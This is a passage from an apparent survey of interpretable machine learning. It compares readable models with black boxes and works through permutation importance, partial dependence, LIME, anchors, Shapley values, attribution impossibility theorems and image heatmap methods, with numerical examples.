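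The most serious reply, which *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* attributes to Watson and colleagues, is that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. *Stop comparing spells* gives an invented example in which a readable model detects 75% of imminent cardiac arrests in intensive care and an opaque one detects 85%. Among 1,000 patients about to have an arrest, the opaque model would warn doctors of 100 more. The same article answers that such gaps often exist because developers have put too little work into the readable model. That is a good reason to work harder on readable models, but it doesn't help a hospital that has already done so and still has the gap. Rudin's milder policy proposal suits this situation. It would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same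 task, so that others could judge whether the gain in accuracy justifies the opacity.

### How much accuracy readability costs

On tables of data, readable models lost little accuracy in most comparisons with older black boxes. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2024) found that readable models lost only 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of AUC. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't.

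*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports nearly equal average AUCs for the EBM and LightGBM, a popular program that combines many decision trees. Across all 40 data sets, 16 of them synthetic, the EBM averaged 0.919 and LightGBM 0.917. On the 24 real data sets, LightGBM was slightly higher, at 0.909 against 0.908.

Newer models have widened the gap. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up a public leaderboard with 51 data sets that they selected by hand from 1,053. It uses Elo ratings, as chess does. A method with a 400-point lead over another should win on about ten data sets for each one it loses. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on a newer model, reprints the leaderboard as it stood in October 2026. The last column below shows how much lower the error of the best method on each data set was than the listed method's,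 on average.

| Method | Elo rating | Gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | 1,410 | 17.1% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

Given the difference between them, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of data sets, though the average gap in error is modest. Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on about 98%. It is one of a group of large networks that developers train in advance on huge numbers of tables. These networks can then predict new rows of an unfamiliar table from its known rows. Rudin's claim that black boxes rarely predict better on such data was reasonable in 2018, but because of these networks it is no longer true in general. The gain can still be small in absolute terms. If a model has an AUC of 0.91, cutting the remaining 0.09 by a fifth raises it to about 0.93, and a bank might decide this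 is not worth giving up a model its customers can read.

Readable models also differ in performance. Billa and colleagues tested 16 of them, nine for predicting quantities and seven for classification, on 216 data sets. The EBM did best overall, but in classification the others did not rank consistently. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a linear model or small tree, moving on to an additive model, and measuring the gain from each step. This seems the right way to find out if a particular bank or hospital faces a trade-off.

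Images are harder because a pixel has no fixed meaning. Pixel 5,000 may show a cheek in one photograph and hair in another, so a curve linking its brightness to the output isn't informative. An additive model of a 112-by-112-pixel color photograph of a face would have 37,632 such curves and would still miss the patterns that make up an eye. Using fewer pixels, as a shorter point score uses fewer inputs, doesn't help either. The network has to build its own features, and readable designs try to make those features meaningful, for example by comparing parts of an image with stored examples or by predicting named concepts first. Linardatos and colleagues call the performance gap between readable models and black boxes in computer vision "unbridgeable". Rudin disagrees and reports that networks using stored examples came close to the accuracy of the black boxes they were built from.

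### Shuffling a feature

When a model is too complex to read, a developer can still run it on many cases and summarise the results. Permutation importance measures how much a model relies on a feature:

1. Measure the model's error on cases that were not part of its training.
2. Shuffle one feature's values among the cases and leave everything else in place.
3. Measure the error again.
4. Repeat the shuffle several times and subtract the original error from the average.

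Suppose a house-price model is wrong by €20,000 on average. If shuffling the floor areas raises this error to €55,000, floor area has an importance of €35,000. If shuffling the room counts raises it only to €24,000, the number of rooms has an importance of €4,000.

Floor area and rooms carry much of the same information, so the model may have happened to rely on area, and an equally accurate model could rank them the other way round. The second figure therefore doesn't show that rooms matter little to buyers. Small importances can also arise by chance. Linardatos and colleagues describe a correction that shuffles the outcomes instead, so that no feature has any real connection with them, and records how important each feature still seems. A real importance should stand out from these chance values.

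### Averaging over homes that do not exist

Partial dependence shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. For a floor area $v$,

$$\text{PD}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v, r_i)$$

where $f$ is the model, $n$ is the number of homes and $r_i$ stands for all the other features of home $i$. In practice, the developer sets every home's floor area to $v$, averages the predicted prices, and repeats this for a range of areas to draw a curve.

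Suppose the data contains four homes of 40, 60, 100 and 120 square metres, with two, three, five and six rooms respectively. To compute the curve at 40 square metres, the developer has to include a 40-square-metre home with six rooms, which is less than seven square metres per room. The data contains no such home, so training did not determine how the model should price it.

The effect on the curve can be large. Suppose the model's price, in thousands of euros, is

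$$f = 4 \times \text{area} + 0.05 \times (\text{area} - 20 \times \text{rooms})^2$$

The second part is zero for all four homes, so it doesn't affect their predicted prices. The predicted price of the 40-square-metre home is 160. With the area set to 40 square metres, the predictions for the four homes are 160, 180, 340 and 480, so the partial dependence is their average, 290. At 60 square metres it is 310, although the predicted price of the real home of that size is 240. The curve suggests that the extra 20 square metres add €20,000, while the predicted prices of the two real homes differ by €80,000.

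Accumulated local effects avoid most of these impossible homes by changing each home only slightly. The developer divides the range of floor areas into narrow intervals with edges $z_0, z_1, z_2$ and so on. For each home, the calculation compares the predictions at the two ends of its own interval, then averages these differences within each interval and adds them up from left to right:

$$\text{ALE}(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{K(v)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \text{ in interval } k} \left[ f(z_k, r_i) - f(z_{k-1}, r_i) \right]$$

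Here $K(v)$ is the interval that contains $v$, and $n_k$ is the number of homes in interval $k$. A final step usually shifts the whole curve so that its average is zero. In the example, the home of 40 square metres falls in the interval from 30 to 50. With two rooms, the model prices it at €125,000 for 30 square metres and €205,000 for 50. The difference of €80,000 over 20 square metres is €4,000 per square metre, the same as the model's rate for real homes.

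Wide intervals bring back unrealistic homes, but narrow ones contain so few homes that the averages become erratic. The curve describes the model rather than the housing market. A model that computed price as 80 × rooms would give the same four prices, but its curve for floor area would be flat.

Both curves are averages, so opposite effects can cancel out, as they can when a developer averages local explanations. Individual conditional expectation plots make opposite effects visible by showing a separate curve for each case.

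### Shares of the variance

In the earlier sensitivity analysis of the credit score, one share of the variance per feature was enough, because the effects of income and debt simply add up. When features act together, analysts need two variance-based sensitivity indices for each, a first-order index $S_i$ and a total index $T_i$:

$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}(E[f \mid x_i])}{\text{Var}(f)} \qquad T_i = \frac{E[\text{Var}(f \mid x_{-i})]}{\text{Var}(f)}$$

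The first is the share of the variance that feature $i$ explains by itself. The second is the share that remains when every other feature, written $x_{-i}$, is known, so it also includes the effects that $i$ has in combination with others. To estimate $T_i$, an analyst runs the model on a random case, then redraws only feature $i$ and runs it again. The index is half the average squared difference between the two outputs, divided by the total variance.

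Suppose a model adds 10 points for homeowners who want a long loan and for renters who want a short one, and subtracts 10 points in the other two cases. If all four combinations are equally common, knowing only whether someone owns a home doesn't help predict the score, so $S_i$ is 0. But for any given loan length, home ownership determines the score, so $T_i$ is 1. Both indices have the same values for loan length. An analyst who looked only at first-order indices would conclude that neither feature mattered.

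These formulas assume that the features vary independently. Floor area and number of rooms tend to rise together, so drawing each separately at random produces the same impossible homes as partial dependence does.

### Why a summary cannot explain one refusal

Suppose permutation importance ranks debt first and missed payments second among the inputs to a bank's black-box model. The bank refuses one applicant who has no debt but has missed several payments, and another who owes €40,000 but has never missed a payment. It can give both applicants this ranking, which is correct for the model as a whole, but the first will look for a debt problem that doesn't exist. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

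A partial dependence curve has the same weakness, because an applicant's own score may rise where the average falls. An individual curve describes one applicant, but it is a local explanation, because the bank has to run the model on that person's file to draw it. With an additive model, the curves that describe the whole model also show how much each feature contributes to an applicant's score, as in the refused loan above. A black box has no such curves, so the bank needs a separate calculation for each applicant it refuses.

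## Scoring the inputs to one prediction: LIME, anchors and Shapley values

A bank can run its own black-box model as often as it likes, and most methods for explaining a single refusal rely on this. They change the applicant's details, record how the output changes, and turn the results into a short summary.

### LIME step by step

A function that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still be close to a straight line near one point. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME on this idea. It has five steps:

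1. Describe the case in terms people understand. For a text, these can be the words it contains. For an image, they can be patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by randomly deleting words, greying out patches or changing values.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
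5. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the weighted copies and read its coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $x$ is the case to explain, $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is the same copy in readable terms. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ adds up the squared differences between the two models' outputs. $D$ is a distance, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. The weight is 37% at distance $\sigma$ and 2% at twice that distance. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues did by ruling out models with more than a fixed number of features. Their program first selects that many features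 with the lasso, a type of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and then fits the final weights.

LIME can reveal faults that accuracy tests miss. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity that classified 94% of new messages correctly. LIME showed that some predictions depended on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

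Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases that LIME cannot handle. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches will not reveal the reason, because the tone is everywhere. If the black box's output curves sharply even close to the case, no linear model will fit it. The user can detect the second problem by measuring how well the linear model reproduces the black box's outputs for the altered copies.

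### Width, seed and stability

The kernel width can reverse an explanation. Suppose a credit model treats a little debt as a sign of experience, so the score rises from 0 by 2 points per thousand euros of debt up to €10,000, then falls by 1 point per thousand. An applicant owes €12,000. With a narrow width, only copies with similar debts count. Debts of €11,000, €12,000 and €13,000 score 19, 18 and 17, so the fitted line falls by 1 point per thousand. With a wide width, copies at €2,000 and €22,000 count almost as much as the original. If all three have equal weight, their scores of 4, 18 and 8 give a line that rises by 0.2 points per thousand. According to the first explanation, the applicant's debt lowers the score, but according to the second, it raises it.

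Nobody has a reliable rule for choosing the width. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that a strongly curved model needs a small width, but that curvature can vary across the input space and the user usually doesn't know it. According to *BayLIME* (2020), the best available strategy is to try several widths and see if the explanations make sense. This is a bad way to check a model, because it favours explanations that people already expected.

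The explanation also depends on the random seed, which determines the altered copies. Ribeiro and colleagues thought their weighting made LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, tested this by explaining the same prediction 20 times, with 1,000 copies each time. They compared the lists of top features using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features two lists share by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five features with two in common score 2/8, or 0.25.

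| Length of list | Tumour, random forest | Sepsis patient 1, recurrent network | Sepsis patient 2, recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

For the tumour, LIME always ranked the same two features highest, but their order often changed between runs. The sepsis model, a network that takes a series of measurements over time, had 600 inputs, and two LIME runs on the same patient's prediction typically agreed on no more than two of the top five inputs.

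Generating more copies removes most of this instability. Zhou and colleagues added a statistical test to LIME. Each time LIME selects a feature, the test checks whether a fresh sample would probably lead to the same choice. If not, the program generates more copies and starts again. With up to 100,000 copies, the sepsis explanations scored 1.0 at most list lengths and never below 0.78. *SAM* (2020) found the same problem with images, where LIME's heatmaps often change with the seed.

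Other versions of LIME use real cases instead of random copies. In one stability test in *ITL-LIME* (2025), standard LIME had a Jaccard index of 0.79, and two methods that use real cases scored 1.0. But stability proves little, because a bank can get the same explanation every time just by fixing the random seed, and an applicant will never learn that another seed would have pointed to other features. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) therefore scores stability separately from fidelity, which measures how closely the simple model matches the black box on the altered copies. Using a non-linear model can improve fidelity. The one in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) had lower errors than LIME on all the paper's data sets, though a non-linear model is harder to read than a list of weights.

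### Anchors

Unlike LIME's coefficients, an anchor shows which other applications the explanation holds for. It is an if-then rule, which for a refused applicant might be "if there are two or more missed payments and the debt is above €10,000, the model refuses". A precision of 0.97 would mean that the model refused 97% of the altered applications that met both conditions, and a coverage of 0.12 would mean that 12% of applications meet them.

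For a rule $A$ that the case $x$ satisfies,

$$\text{precision}(A) = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\big), \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P(z \text{ satisfies } A)$$

where $z$ is a random altered case. In the formulation that *MAnchors* (2025) uses, the search looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those that very probably reach a set precision, often 0.95. The program can't test every rule. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early account of the method, describes a search that adds one condition at a time, samples until one candidate is clearly more precise than the others, and stops when the rule is precise enough. Calculating coverage can be expensive, so the standard software prefers the shortest rule, as *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) explains. Short rules tend to cover more cases.

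*A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021) gives a medical example in which an anchor with a single condition, a code for cancer that has spread, was enough for the model to predict death. Its precision was 0.96 and its coverage was 0.22. Anchors do not always cover this much, and one that covers almost nobody does little more than describe the applicant. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) found that all the anchors it tested exceeded the 0.95 precision threshold, but their coverage was relatively high only for simpler models and dropped for LightGBM.

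An anchor gives conditions that were enough for a refusal, but changing them may not be enough for an approval. If an applicant treats the anchor as a list of things to fix and gets their debt below €10,000, the rule above no longer applies, but the model may still refuse them because of their income.

### Shapley values

In 1953, the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a game among players who had earned them together. Applied to a model, the rule treats the features as the players and the output as the winnings. According to *shapr* (2025), Štrumbelj and Kononenko were the first to use it to explain predictions, in 2010. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made it popular under the name SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations.

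Suppose a model has two features, A and B. With no features known, the expected score is 20. With A alone known it is 50, with B alone 30, and with both 80. There are 60 points to divide. The amount that a feature adds depends on what is already known, so the rule takes the average over every possible order:

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 50 − 20 = 30 | 80 − 50 = 30 |
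| B first, then A | 80 − 30 = 50 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Average | 40 | 20 |

A receives 40 and B receives 20, which sum to 60. For $n$ features, with $v(S)$ as the expected score when only the features in the set $S$ are known, the share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features it is always one half.

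Four requirements, or axioms, lead to this formula and no other. *Explaining the "Why* (2026) lists them as follows:

- Completeness: the shares add up to the whole amount.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set receives zero.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set receive equal shares.
- Linearity: if a game is the sum of two games, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

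Splitting the worked case into three smaller games shows why these conditions allow only one set of scores. The first game has a value of 30 whenever A is known, the second has a value of 10 whenever B is known, and the third has a value of 20 only when both are known. B is a dummy in the first game, so A must receive all 30. Likewise, B must receive all 10 in the second. The features are interchangeable in the third, so each receives 10. Linearity then gives A 30 + 10 = 40 and B 10 + 10 = 20. Games with any number of features can be split in the same way.

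Lundberg and Lee derive the formula from a slightly different set of properties. One of them, consistency, requires that a feature's share not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. They conclude that LIME, with its hand-picked weights, violates either consistency or completeness. Their proof takes the definition of $v(S)$ as given, and much of the later dispute is about how to define it.

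Shapley values are easy to confuse with weights. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. Take the credit score 2 × income − 3 × debt, with both amounts in thousands of euros and an average debt of €10,000. An applicant who owes €15,000 gets −3 × 5 = −15 for debt, while one who owes €4,000 gets −3 × (−6) = +18. The second value is positive because this applicant owes less than average, even though more debt would lower their score. LIME would give debt a coefficient of about −3 for both applicants.

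### Avoiding the exponential sum

The exact formula requires a value for every set of features, and each additional feature doubles the number of sets. Ten features have 1,024 sets, and 30 have more than a billion. Each value is an average over many runs of the model. Computing exact Shapley values for neural networks in general is #P-hard, so a fast method that always works is very unlikely to exist.

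KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the values from a sample of the sets. It works like LIME: it removes features, records the outputs, and fits a linear model. But it weights each altered copy by how many of the $n$ features it keeps, rather than by a distance that the user has to choose:

$$\text{weight}(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

With four features, a set of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a set of two gets 0.125. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, so the fitted model must match the output exactly for both. In the worked case, the shares must therefore sum to 60, and the regression minimises (30 − φ_A)² + (10 − φ_B)² under that constraint, which again gives 40 and 20. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that regression gave much more accurate estimates for non-linear models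 than averaging over a sample of orders. The estimates still vary from run to run when the program samples only some of the sets.

TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes an algorithm that goes down each tree and tracks what proportion of all feature sets would end in each leaf. For $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves and depth $D$, the number of steps grows with $TLD^2$. That is about 1.2 million steps for 500 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, whereas 40 features have more than a trillion possible sets. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduced $D^2$ to $D$. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that the result is exact only for a specific form of $v(S)$.

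*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) made exact values for neural networks more practical to compute. It divides the feature sets into groups, proves upper and lower limits on what a feature can add within each group, and splits the groups further until the limits are close enough. The standard exact program ran out of memory above about a million sets. Verified SHAP reached 33 million and gave tight limits for a data set with 60 features, or about 10¹⁸ sets. It failed to find tight limits on three smaller data sets, so the number of features alone doesn't determine the difficulty.

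Boetius and colleagues could also check the estimators against exact values on larger problems than before. LeverageSHAP, a 2025 method, was more accurate than KernelSHAP. Another, TreeMSR, was accurate on some data sets but inaccurate on others.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

A credit model cannot run without a value for debt, so the software has to fill in something for a feature that is supposed to be unknown. Two solutions dominate, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022):

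$$\text{marginal: } v(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad\qquad \text{conditional: } v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

$x_S$ stands for the applicant's known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the unknown ones. The marginal version, also called interventional, takes the unknown values from other people's files, whether or not those people share the applicant's known values. The conditional version averages only over people who do. The two versions agree when the features are independent.

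The four homes from the partial dependence example show the difference. They have 40, 60, 100 and 120 square metres and two, three, five and six rooms, respectively. Suppose a model computes the price, in thousands of euros, as 4 × area and ignores the number of rooms. The average predicted price is 320 and the predicted price of the 100-square-metre home is 400, so the difference to divide between the two features is 80. The marginal version gives 80 to area and 0 to rooms. In the conditional version, either feature alone raises the expected price to 400, because the only home with five rooms is the one with 100 square metres. Area and rooms therefore receive 40 each, although the model does not use the number of rooms.

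The marginal version fails in a different way. Suppose the model also adds 200 to the price of any home with less than ten square metres per room. The data contains no such home, so all four prices stay the same. To explain the price of the smallest home, the marginal version combines its 40 square metres with the five and six rooms of the larger homes, which triggers the surcharge. The home costs 160 less than average, and the calculation splits this difference into −110 for area and −50 for rooms, although the surcharge applies to no home in the data. Developers can also design a model so that LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations of how it treats real cases.

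Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but their shortcut for computing it assumed independent features and so produced marginal values. *shapr* warns that such values can mislead when features depend strongly on each other, and offers software for conditional ones. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues for the marginal version on causal grounds. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, calls the conditional approach "fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that only the marginal version always gives zero to a feature that has no effect on the output. The marginal version is now more common, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026).

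For an applicant who asks how the model used their file, the marginal version is the better choice because it gives no weight to features the model doesn't use. The conditional version can help an auditor who suspects indirect discrimination. If a model uses occupation but not gender, and the auditor adds gender to the data as an unused feature, conditional values can reveal the connection between the two. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate. To interpret the Shapley values a bank reports, the reader needs to know which version it used.

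### Credit for features that did not matter

The two versions of Shapley values agree when features are independent, but they can still mislead. Suppose a model gives every homeowner a score of 50 and gives renters one point for each €1,000 of savings. Half of all applicants own a home, average savings are €20,000, and savings and ownership are unrelated. A homeowner with €80,000 in savings gets a score of 50.

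The applicant scores 50 and the average is 35, so there are 15 points to divide. Knowing only that the applicant owns a home raises the expected score from 35 to 50. Knowing only their savings raises it to 65, because half the people in the average are renters. Home ownership therefore adds 15 points when it comes first and subtracts 15 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Savings add 30 points when they come first and nothing when they come second, so they receive all 15 points. Yet this applicant would have scored 50 with any amount of savings, because they own a home.

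In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) prove results of this kind for models that use different linear formulas in different regions, as many neural networks do. These results arise because the average includes cases from regions where the model applies another formula. LIME has the same weakness. Amoukou and Brunel propose dividing the cases into groups in which the model relies on similar features, then measuring how much worse the predictions in each group become without a given feature.

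Other critics call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one rule that is sufficient for the output and has no redundant conditions. In the example, "owns a home" is such a rule, and savings appear in none. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives cases in which exact Shapley values are zero for relevant features and non-zero for irrelevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes-or-no features, there are functions for which an irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one. The proof doesn't show how often this happens with models that people use.

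In defense of the Shapley values, they measure how much the expected score changes, on average, as the features become known, and in the example the savings do change it. This is a fair defense of the arithmetic, but it won't help the homeowner, who has no reason to care about renters.

Another reply is that the failures come from the choice of $v(S)$, so Shapley's rule can be kept. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) sets out properties that $v(S)$ needs to avoid these failures, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) builds new scores on a function modelled on voting power, where a coalition either wins or loses. If a set of features wins when it is sufficient for the output, home ownership correctly receives 1 and savings receive 0. However, the new functions are at least as hard to compute as the old ones, and the scores no longer divide up the 15 points.

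### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that we cannot safely infer from a positive Shapley value that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a value of zero that the feature has no effect, though people often make both inferences. The main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes between a baseline and the input.

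In a model with one feature, such as an applicant's debt, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output minus the average output over the baseline cases. If the applicant's score is 60 and the average is 45, the attribution is +15, whether the score rises or falls at the applicant's current level of debt. Changing the model's outputs at very different levels of debt can produce any average, and therefore any attribution, without changing how the model behaves near the applicant. By linearity, the argument extends to models with many features.

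In the general theorem, a user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the case, such as "rises with debt" and "falls with debt". Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of being right when the first or the second description is true, in the worst case over all models that fit it. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

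which is no better than tossing a coin. It has two main conditions. The feature must be able to vary around its current value, and some baseline cases must lie outside the range that the user asks about. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces that bend in the required places. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this condition, but linear models don't.

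The theorem applies only to attribution methods that are complete and linear, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* presents it as a limit on every attribution method. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient, the model's slope at the input, reliably shows whether a small enough change matters. The theorem is also a worst-case result, and real training might never produce the models used in the proof.

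They proved that, for a simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution is wrong in 25% to 50% of cases on average. They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three of images. Using 20 cases from each data set, they tested whether attributions could reveal if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. LIME and gradients were sometimes much better on tables, but no method did clearly better than chance on images.

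*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are correlated. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. As with permutation importance, one house-price model may rely mostly on floor area and an equally accurate one mostly on the number of rooms. A faithful ranking puts area first for one model and rooms first for the other, while a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features unranked.

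Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model to answer it. They calculate that, if a model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a reaction to a ten-pixel watermark at least 90% of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, but checking one specific change, such as €5,000 less debt, takes a single run.

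## Heatmaps for image models

LIME and SHAP can explain an image classifier, but someone usually has to group the pixels into patches first, because even a small photograph has tens of thousands of inputs. Heatmap methods score each pixel, or each cell of a regular grid, by its contribution to the output and show the scores as colours, often with red for the highest. Some compute the scores by working backwards through the network from the output to the pixels. Others hide parts of the image and record how the output changes.

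### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest heatmap shows gradients. A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the score for a class, such as "dog", would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Software computes gradients with backpropagation, the method also used to adjust a network's parameters during training. It starts at the output and calculates, layer by layer, how strongly each number in the network affects the score. One forward run and one backward run give the gradients of all the pixels. The maps tend to look speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their maps.

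A gradient describes only tiny changes, so it can be zero for a feature that matters a lot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline, x = 0. Similarly, once a photograph contains enough stripes to raise the score for "tiger cat" to its maximum, making the stripes slightly stronger doesn't change the score, so they can be blank in the gradient map.

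Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

This is the distance between the two values of feature $i$, multiplied by the average slope along the line. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. The distance is 2, so the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

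Like Shapley values, these attributions should add up to the output's rise above the baseline, a property called completeness, so developers can check the calculation by comparing the two. Software averages the slopes at evenly spaced points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value. With only five points in the example (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0), the average slope is 0.4 and the result is 0.8, which is 0.2 too low, so the developer would need to use more points.

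Integrated gradients and Shapley values can still disagree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, which change from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole increase of 1 to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line between those points. Shapley values attribute one half to each input, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

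The usual baseline for images is a black picture, because it contains no objects. But if a pixel is also black in the photograph, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, and so is its attribution. The map would therefore leave the black pupils of the eyes blank even if a face network relied on them. With a white baseline, the pupils could receive attribution, but the whites of the eyes would be blank.

### Passing relevance from layer to layer

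Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share again, and continues until it reaches the pixels. A neuron is a unit that computes one number. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, describe several rules for the division. In the basic one, neuron $j$ receives

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

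where $a_j$ is the neuron's value, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the layer above, and $R_k$ is the relevance of $k$. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 10 and its three inputs contributed 8, 4 and −2 to its value. The basic rule gives them 8, 4 and −2. A popular variant, the z⁺ rule, ignores negative contributions and gives them 6.7, 3.3 and 0.

Most of the networks in these studies use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In a simple ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same map as multiplying each pixel by its gradient. Guided Backpropagation also computes gradients, but sets negative ones to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU. Its maps show crisp outlines of objects, which made it popular.

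LRP's backward pass gives the relevance of every neuron along the way as well as the heatmap, a practical advantage described in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022). Its weakness, according to Sundararajan and colleagues, is that two networks with identical outputs for every possible input can get different maps. The explanation an affected person receives could then depend on how a developer happened to build the network.

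### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows where its pattern occurs and how strongly. An early method, class activation mapping (CAM), multiplies each feature map in the last convolutional layer by its weight for the class and adds up the results. This works only if the network averages each feature map and feeds the averages directly into its output layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended it to other convolutional networks by calculating the weights from gradients:

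$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

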